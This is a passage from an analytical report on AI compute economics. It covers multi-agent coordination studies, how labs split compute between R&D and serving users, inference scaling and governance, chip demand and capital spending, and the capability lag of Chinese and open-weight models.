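| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the lead agent then combines their findings. A single agent with the same budget ran out of steps before it had covered everything. By contrast, making a wall in PlanCraft requires looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting, in that order. The team of agents assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and both used tokens on unnecessary work.

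The average effect across all benchmarks and groups was −0.3%, so adding agents without regard to the task gave no overall benefit. The independent groups' poor results are not evidence against voting, because their final step joined the outputs without comparing them. The software-bug and command-line results come from only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little.

Kim and colleagues suggest that groups stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule matched 15 of 16 cases on the two benchmarks they added later, but the statistical term for it is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks. A low single-agent score also doesn't ensure that a group will help, since groups gained little on BrowseComp-Plus and mostly did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench. How well the task divides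 explains the contrast between finance and PlanCraft more directly.

The study fixed the total budget at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, which is very small for agents. A single agent took 7.2 turns, with about 670 tokens per turn, while the hybrid groups took 44.3 turns, with about 110 tokens per turn. The number of turns rose roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a group more than tripled its turns. Part of the loss from coordination therefore reflects a budget too small for any agent to reason properly. A company with many chips would raise the budget, and the study does not establish how the groups would then compare.

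Experiments with up to nine agents also found limits to the benefit of adding more. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from more than five under a lead agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar range for teams that build web applications, with token use per agent lowest at about eight agents. Total token use still grew with team size. The result concerns efficiency per agent, so it does not show that eight agents build a better application than one.

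### Anthropic's research system

Results from a commercial product are more favourable. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature in which a lead agent plans a search, starts several subagents and combines what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system divided the work among subagents and found them, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

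The team also used far more compute. In Anthropic's data, single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic has not published the test or said that the team and the single agent had equal budgets. The company, which earns money from token use, says multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, token count alone accounted for 80% of the variation in results.

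A team still offers more than a longer chain of thought, because it can search through far more material. A single agent can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and Anthropic's system saves its plan separately because anything beyond 200,000 tokens gets cut off. Each subagent reads in its own context and passes on a short summary. The equal-budget study of multi-hop questions found an advantage for groups in this situation, when a single agent no longer makes good use of its context.

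In June 2025, Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for groups of agents, because it has fewer parts that agents can do in parallel and agents were not yet good at coordinating as they worked. Kim and colleagues later measured slight losses on software bugs, which is consistent with that view.

### Coordination as a technique

How agents work together can matter as much as how much compute they use. On BrowseComp-Plus, independent agents succeeded about 21% of the time and decentralised ones 35%, on the same average budget. Anthropic's early system started 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave vague instructions, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic addressed these problems with better instructions. The lead agent now has to give each subagent an objective,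 an output format and clear limits. It uses one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten only for complex research.

Such instructions take almost no compute to run, and Anthropic has published examples, so a small laboratory can copy them. But the largest benefit goes to those who can afford to run teams of agents and have enough valuable tasks that can be split among them.

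Teams can also save time where they do not improve the answer. If a share *s* of a task has to proceed in sequence and *n* agents divide the rest evenly, they finish faster than one agent by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

Under Amdahl's law, the share of a task that must be done in order limits how much extra agents can speed it up. If that share is a fifth, ten agents are 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can be more than five times as fast. Anthropic reports that running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. A 90% cut is a tenfold speedup, which is possible only if at most a tenth of the work has to happen in order. That is plausible for reading many web pages but much less so for tracing a bug.

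Developers could also use RL to train a model to delegate, rather than relying on instructions alone. Each rollout would then include the work of a whole team of agents. At Anthropic's ratio of nearly four to one, a group of 16 attempts at one question, the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, would take as many tokens as 60 attempts by a single agent. A single score for the final result would also not show whether the lead agent divided the task badly or a subagent made a mistake, so the training signal per token would be even weaker than in ordinary RL for reasoning. A verifier that could score each part separately would reduce this waste, and a laboratory that had one would need fewer chips to train the same skill.

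## What a large chip fleet is used for

Longer RL runs, repeated sampling and teams of agents compete for chips with the rest of a laboratory's work. A laboratory uses its chips in five main ways. Final training runs produce the models it releases. Experiments test which ideas are worth including in those runs. Data generation produces rollouts for RL and synthetic data, meaning text or worked solutions that one model writes to train another. The remaining chips serve users or run agents inside the company, for instance to write its code. These uses overlap, since the rollouts for a released model's RL are part of its final training run.

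### How companies divide their compute

OpenAI rented almost all its chips in 2024, so its cloud bills cover nearly its whole fleet. Epoch AI estimated those bills from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure is an accounting charge for one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes two years, which makes the actual research bill for 2024 $2 billion and total research and development (R&D) compute $5 billion.

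Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculate that 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute, or about $480 million, went to the final training runs of released models. That is 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending. The rest of the R&D compute went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

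Most of the $480 million was probably for GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges works out to about 185 million GPU-hours, or 63 times the reported total for V3 and R1.

The investor documents date from September 2024 and include a forecast for the last quarter, so these sums are approximate. But the main result holds even if they are far off. With the most chips, the longest run and the highest rental price that Epoch AI considers likely, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute.

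Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in a year, and Denain and Wu estimate that 22.6% of it went into final runs. For Z.ai, the figures are $216 million and 12.3%. These percentages are shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently because jobs fail or wait for one another, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP.

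If DeepSeek's final runs made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of its R&D compute, the $5.87 million for V3 and R1 would imply total R&D compute of $26 million to $61 million. This range is only illustrative, because DeepSeek has not published how it divides its compute. A cheap final run is a poor guide to the size of the fleet behind it, because the run's price depends on what the company already knew when it started, and the company may have used far more compute to learn that.

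A developer can use less compute for a model's final training run while its fleet does more computation in total. Epoch AI believes OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole, including experiments.

Newer figures show that the division changes quickly. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, published in October 2026, includes its accounts but does not disclose how it divides its compute. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates the division from the company's costs.

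| Company and period | Compute spending | Serving users | R&D and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 26% | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17 billion | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | at most 44% | at least 52% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $9.0 billion | at most 27% | at least 66% |

The rest of Anthropic's compute went to people who use its model Claude for free. The share for serving customers rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had more demand than it could serve and couldn't sell time on the chips it kept for research, so the fall doesn't mean that its customers wanted less.

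### Do chips or researchers find the techniques?

If companies find better techniques by running experiments, compute is partly responsible for progress usually credited to technique. The argument that experiments are the bottleneck depends on ideas being hard to judge at small scale. A better RL recipe can look worse in a short run, and the transformer's advantage over older designs seems to grow with compute. Companies that rely on small tests may therefore pick the wrong method.

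Suppose a reliable test needs a tenth of the compute used to train V3, or about 279,000 GPU-hours. V3's cluster of 2,048 chips could complete 64 such tests a year if it did nothing else, while a fleet of 50,000 chips could complete about 1,570. Denain and Wu add that companies at the frontier have many plausible directions to explore, so they need more tests than companies that follow them.

People who think talent and ideas are the bottleneck can reply that good researchers need fewer tests, because they choose better ideas and learn more from each failure. Some valuable techniques also take little compute to test. Refinements that save the same factor of compute at every scale show their benefit in small models, and the 32-bit fix to RL training came from understanding a mismatch between two programs. Meta also used far more GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B than DeepSeek used for V3, but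 chips alone did not give Meta DeepSeek's methods.

Companies behind the frontier can also learn from the leaders and run fewer experiments, so Denain and Wu expected them to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But MiniMax's share falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The evidence is weak because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

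Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Let *K* be a laboratory's compute for experiments and *L* its research labour, both relative to what it has now. If the two start out equally important, a standard formula for research output is

*Y* = (½ · *K*^*q* + ½ · *L*^*q*)^(1/*q*), with *q* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

The table shows how output changes when the laboratory adds chips but no researchers. The formula is undefined at *σ* = 1, so the table uses its limit there, √(*K* · *L*).

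| Elasticity of substitution (*σ*) | Output with 10x compute | Output with 1,000x compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x |
| 2 | 4.3x | 266x |

When *σ* is below one, the scarcer input limits output. At *σ* = 0.5, for example, adding chips alone can at most double output, and the same is true of adding researchers alone. Plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other when *σ* is above one.

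Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate *σ*, which measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the basic version, compute and researchers are substitutes. The other version accounts for experiments having to grow with the largest models, and it finds that the two are complements, so a shortage of either holds research back. The dispute still depends on whether small experiments are good enough, and four companies provide too little data to decide that.

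The answer also affects how useful it is for a company to run agents internally. Agents that write code and design experiments add research labour, but they run on chips that could otherwise run those experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the automation of AI research, projects that a leading company will eventually use 35% of its compute on experiments, 20% on synthetic data and only 5–10% on running the AI researchers themselves. These figures are guesses, but they illustrate that if experiments are the bottleneck, even a company with unlimited AI researchers would still want a larger fleet.

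### How many copies a fleet can run

Once a company has trained a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it. Suppose a fleet generates 10 million tokens a second. If the model answers directly in 1,000 tokens, the fleet completes 10,000 tasks a second. If a new method makes the model much better but needs 100,000 tokens per task, the fleet completes only 100 a second.

| | 1,000 tokens per task | 100,000 tokens per task |
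|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per second | 10,000 | 100 |
| Simultaneous copies, if each task takes 20 seconds | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Time per task, if 200,000 copies run | 20 seconds | 33 minutes |

The company can run a hundredth as many copies at the old pace, or the same number at a hundredth of the pace. Keeping the old pace would require generating 5,000 tokens a second for each task, which is realistic when the tokens are split across parallel attempts but hardly realistic for a single chain of thought.

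Toby Ord based a policy argument on this arithmetic in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), published less than a month after R1. He revised it in October for the AI policy research organisation GovAI as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). Both versions start from the possibility that pretraining stops growing quickly and companies put most additional compute into running models. Amodei had estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could then run millions of copies of it. Ord argues that if the model needs 100 times as much compute per task as an equally capable model whose ability came from pretraining, the company can deploy it on only 1% as many tasks.

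The 1% figure overstates the difference, because a model with more pretraining usually takes more compute to run. In the February version, Ord suggests that a tenfold increase in test-time compute is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in pretraining compute (0.7 orders of magnitude), so a hundredfold increase is equivalent to about a 25-fold increase. If the developer follows the Chinchilla recommendation, a model with 25 times the pretraining compute has five times as many parameters and takes five times as much compute per token. The fleet could therefore run about 5% as many copies of the model that reasons for longer, not 1%.

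Several of Ord's other conclusions follow from the high cost per task:

- The first AI systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people. If a system would have cost $1 an hour and needs 100 times the compute, it costs $100. Its owner could not immediately earn large profits and spend them on more copies, and governments and safety researchers would have time to study it.
- Stolen or freely published weights would be worth less, because whoever uses them at scale still has to pay for the compute.
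- Users with more money would get better answers, whereas for a while everyone had got much the same model for about a dollar a day.
- Companies could spread the work over many smaller data centres, which governments would find harder to monitor.

The October version is more cautious about model weights. Someone who wants help with a few dangerous tasks, such as making a chemical weapon, doesn't need to run a model at scale. Cheap access to the weights and a lot of compute per question are enough, so longer reasoning increases the number of models that could be dangerous.

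Ord also sees a problem for laws that apply only to models above a threshold of training compute. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and California's SB 53 sets it at 10²⁶. He gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more compute per task and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. In February he said this could make the whole approach unworkable. By October he thought thresholds might still be worth keeping, because present methods stop helping after a few tenfold increases in compute per task, and the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute.

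The number of copies could recover if companies use long reasoning to train the next model. DeepMind did something similar with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. A network that suggested moves guided a search through thousands of positions. DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of the search, then repeated the cycle with the improved network. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, about the level of a human professional. The network alone could now provide much of the skill that had at first required a search, using a small fraction of the compute per move.

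If this method worked for language models, each cycle would use a lot of compute inside the company, but the finished model could give good answers with few tokens. Ord notes that a company could then improve its best model without outsiders knowing. He also says that no laboratory had yet made the method work on language models, and that it may soon stop producing gains or work only in subjects where a program can check the answers.

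Ord expected the cost of serving each customer to become more important relative to the cost of development, which might leave more room for small companies. This had not happened at Anthropic by the first half of 2026, despite two years of models that reason at length. In that half-year, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers who paid it $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Serving took 15% of revenue, down from 88% a year earlier, and most compute still went into development.

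### Whether efficiency cut demand

The pessimistic reading of R1 implied that companies would need fewer chips once each chip could do more. Under the Jevons effect they would need more, but this requires a price elasticity of demand above one. If the price of an answer halves and people buy three times as many answers, total spending rises by 50% and the elasticity is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. If they buy only 1.5 times as many, spending falls by 25% and the elasticity is about 0.6.

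A company that already owns chips wants to know what each will earn. Let a technique multiply the work of every chip by *m* while the number of chips stays fixed. To sell all the additional work, owners have to lower its price by a factor of *m*^(1/*ε*), where *ε* is the elasticity, so the revenue from each chip changes by a factor of

*m*^(1 − 1/*ε*).

For *m* = 4, a chip earns 1.6 times as much if the elasticity *ε* is 1.5, but a quarter as much if it is 0.5. Investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 were in effect betting that the elasticity was low.

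The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. Amodei writes in his essay on DeepSeek that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price per token. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions was falling about 40-fold a year. For other tests and levels of performance, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Prices per token exaggerate the fall when newer models write longer answers. Anthropic's claims for its September 2026 releases avoid this problem because they are per task. Tom's Hardware reports that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5.

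Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion because suppliers had delivered capacity late.

Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before its shares fell. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it reported nearly three times as much, $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that sales to the largest cloud companies rose 71% in a year, while sales to smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses rose 195%.

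So the prediction of falling demand was wrong for at least the first 21 months. The sales figures alone don't prove that efficiency caused the growth, because models also became better over the same period and people wanted more from them at any price. Suppose the work done per chip rises tenfold and the number of chips in use rises fourfold. If nothing else changed, the elasticity is 1.6. But if better models also made people want ten times as much work at the old price, the elasticity is only 0.6, and the number of chips would have grown tenfold without the efficiency gain.

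Data on individual services are better suited to an estimate, but they have the same weakness. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the quarterly results of five technology companies, gives figures for Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling access to AI models. The number of tokens it processed rose nearly 17-fold in a year, and spending by large customers rose nearly sevenfold. If both figures covered the same customers, the price per token would have fallen by almost 60%, and the elasticity would be about 3. But the token figure covers the whole platform, while the spending figure covers only large customers, and some of the growth must come from new models and new customers.

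Not all the spending depends on reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together owned about a third of it, but they also needed chips for cloud customers and the systems that choose what people see online.

### Whether the chips repay their cost

Companies buy chips because they expect to earn money with them. High sales therefore show that buyers did not share the fears of January 2025, but they could be wrong about whether the chips will pay for themselves.

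By late 2026, the largest buyers' capital spending exceeded the cash they earned from operations. Murugaboopathy (2026) reports in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together earned $542.9 billion from operations in the first nine months of the year and spent $556.9 billion on capital projects. A year earlier, they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. In the third quarter, Amazon invested $75.9 billion, earned $42.4 billion from operations and took on $48.1 billion of long-term debt.

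Investors have become less patient. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) describes how Meta's shares fell after results that had looked strong at first. *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100 fell more than 5.8% during October, amid doubts about how soon AI spending would pay off. These price movements are no better evidence than Nvidia's fall in 2025. A company building data centres also normally runs a cash deficit, since it pays for them at the start and earns from them over several years. 王 cites a forecast by the rating agency S&P that the cash flow of six large spenders will recover only by 2029.

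Customer revenue is better evidence, and it is mixed for the model developers. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 did not earn back its development costs in the four months before OpenAI replaced it, although the research may also help later models. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic made its first operating profit that quarter, nearly $1 billion, but still lost $693 million over the half-year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).

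Anthropic has since committed to buying far more compute than its current revenue could pay for. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, compared with revenue of about $46 billion a year at the second quarter's pace. Some of this spending returns to the investors who finance it, because Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power.

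A chip owner's return depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. A server that costs $100,000 and lasts five years has to earn $20,000 a year after running costs to recover its price, before interest. If newer chips make it uncompetitive after three years, it has to earn about $33,000 a year. A better technique can keep old chips useful for longer by getting more work out of them, but only if demand grows enough to keep the price of that work from collapsing.

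## Laboratories with fewer chips and how far behind they are

Laboratories with few chips should by now match those with many if R1 showed that large stocks of chips had lost their value, but they should still trail if better techniques make every chip more useful. Chinese companies provide the best available test, because US export controls limit the chips they can buy. Most also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so outsiders can examine their work closely.

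### Measuring lag in months

A follower's lag on a given day is the time since the leaders last had nothing better than its best model that day. Epoch AI calculates this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The best American models stayed near 150 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, on 18 November 2025. K2.6 was therefore five months behind at release. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the leaders' advantage over K2.6 from 6.1 to 7.8 points. The lag in months did not jump, because it is counted from the date the leaders passed K2.6's score.

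News reports often mix up three comparisons. The first is between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

The second lag is between open and closed models from any country. Epoch AI puts it at four months for January to May 2026, compared with three months for 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure is based on a rule that treats an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. Requiring a strictly higher score gives six months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, so the different rules and periods explain much of the difference between four months and seven.

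The third covers only hacking and related skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer result for October 2026, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

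Based on its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be eight months behind in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model level with GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

| Comparison | Source | Models or period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, many subjects | Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | 7 (range 4–14) |
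| Chinese and US models, five subjects | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| Chinese and US models, several subjects | CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| Open and closed models, many subjects | Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 (6 by the strict rule) |
| Open and closed models, cyber only | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 4–7 |
| Open and closed models, cyber only | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 |

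### Tests that favour followers

The choice of benchmark can change the estimated lag by half a year. According to the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
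| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (translating programs, not public) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

V4 Pro did well on the familiar public tests and much worse on the two that its developers could not have seen in full. DeepSeek may have tuned the model to public benchmarks, but that would not explain why V4 Pro was also far behind on the hacking exercises, which are public. Part of the explanation must also be that the leading models all score close to 100% on the easier tests, which leaves little room for a gap.

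CAISI combines the results using a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time.

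CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to lead, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also ran the model on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA, which makes a faulty setup unlikely. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from other data, finding that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate. According to the post, however, companies hosting open models sometimes run them badly, which would make the gap look too large on private tests.

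Impressions of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, differed widely. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web interfaces, in a ranking by the evaluator Arena. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published tests in which K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 also never gained full control in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs programs in Google's Chrome browser, whereas the leading models did so in about 20. Both results can be right, because Moonshot may have caught up in one skill and not in another.

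Performance gaps given as percentages are also easy to misread as lags in time. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap in performance from Stanford University's AI Index. A gap of that size can mean a lag of a few weeks on a test where scores are rising quickly, or a year on one where they have nearly stopped rising.

### The lag to expect from a shortage of chips

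The difference in compute is much larger than the difference in test scores. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. A lag of about seven months looks short given these ratios, but it doesn't by itself show that chips matter little.

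The conclusion doesn't follow, because fast progress makes every lag short. Suppose a follower always has 1/*q* of the leader's compute and uses the same techniques. If the leader's compute grows by a factor of *c* each year and techniques improve by a factor of *a*, the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *c* · *a*. The follower then trails by

ln *q* / ln(*c* · *a*) years.

The table uses *c* = 4, the yearly growth of the largest training runs that Epoch AI used in the forecast described earlier. For technique, it uses several of the published estimates.

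| Improvement in technique per year (*a*) | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag with a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7x | 11.6 months | 14.0 months |
| 4x | 10.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 6x | 8.7 months | 10.5 months |
| 10x | 7.5 months | 9.0 months |

A tenfold shortage of compute should therefore put a laboratory seven and a half to twelve months behind. The observed lags are at the short end of this range or below it, so followers do somewhat better than their chips alone would predict. For the sixteenfold gap and a sixfold yearly improvement in technique, the table predicts a lag of 10.5 months, while 80,000 Hours reports six and a half. To make up the four months, Chinese laboratories need to get about three times as much from each unit of compute as the leaders do.

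The calculation assumes that multipliers are constant and that the ratio of final training runs equals the ratio of fleets, and neither is certain. A lag of the predicted length also wouldn't prove that compute caused it, because the leaders also have more money, higher salaries and more customers, and these advantages tend to go together. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the ECI from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States, which counts against the strongest claims that better techniques can replace large fleets. If large fleets had stopped mattering, some company with a small one should have taken the lead at least briefly.

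Comparisons of individual models are much less tidy. Epoch AI lists estimates of training compute beside the ECI scores:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
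| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

If the estimate for Grok 4 is right, xAI used about 120 times as much compute for it as DeepSeek used for V3.2. Grok 4 came out five months earlier than V3.2 and scores one point higher. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 is inefficient for its size. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as V3.2, came out four months earlier and scores 3.5 points higher.

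### DeepSeek after R1

DeepSeek's own models are the best evidence that technique matters. Between V3 and V3.2, estimated training compute rose by only 27%, but the score rose by 13 points, a larger gap than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Much of the gain came from RL, and V3.2 also reasons at length before it answers, so some of the compute has moved from training to use. DeepSeek reports that post-training V3.2 took more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. For R1, the share was about 5% in GPU-hours. So DeepSeek was also moving away from Amodei's crossover point, though more slowly than xAI.

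The same report says that V3.2 has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek trained it with less compute, and that the company plans to scale up pretraining. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Both statements suggest that DeepSeek had not found a substitute for compute.

After R1, DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, with encouragement from the authorities. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the attempt had failed because of persistent technical problems, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips to run the model. The failed attempt delayed a release planned for May. Training is harder for a new type of chip because thousands of chips have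 to exchange data constantly for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can stop the process. Running a finished model requires far fewer chips to work together.

DeepSeek is still pursuing domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that it is moving its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Such a change takes scarce engineering time, which is itself a disadvantage of losing access to Nvidia.

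V4 Pro, released in April 2026, is strongest on price. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar ability and a similar price per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher across the seven. The difference is much bigger against larger models. On hacking tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both always solved, AISI calculated a cost per task of $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 Pro. These are list prices, which include whatever margin or subsidy the seller chooses, so they don't show that V4 Pro needs 45 times less compute.

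For many buyers, a model eight months behind the best is a good offer at that price. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. On this account, followers became serious commercial competitors a year and a half after investors panicked over R1, though they still had not caught up.

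### Learning from the leaders

Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI says a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by inventing better techniques, copying the leaders' techniques, or training on the output of the leaders' models. Each method narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller laboratory more than the leaders.

Invention is the weakest of the three explanations. The leading laboratories can run more experiments, they pay junior researchers about twice as much even after adjusting for living costs, and they can copy whatever DeepSeek publishes. OpenAI and Google also developed the transformer-based language model, scaling laws and the first reasoning models. Still, a shortage of chips gives engineers a reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek's compressed memory and GRPO are real advances.

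Copying a method is faster than inventing it. Several laboratories had reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months from limited public information. Even so, a follower that learned a leader's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Z.ai spend more on experiments than on final runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of the cost of research.

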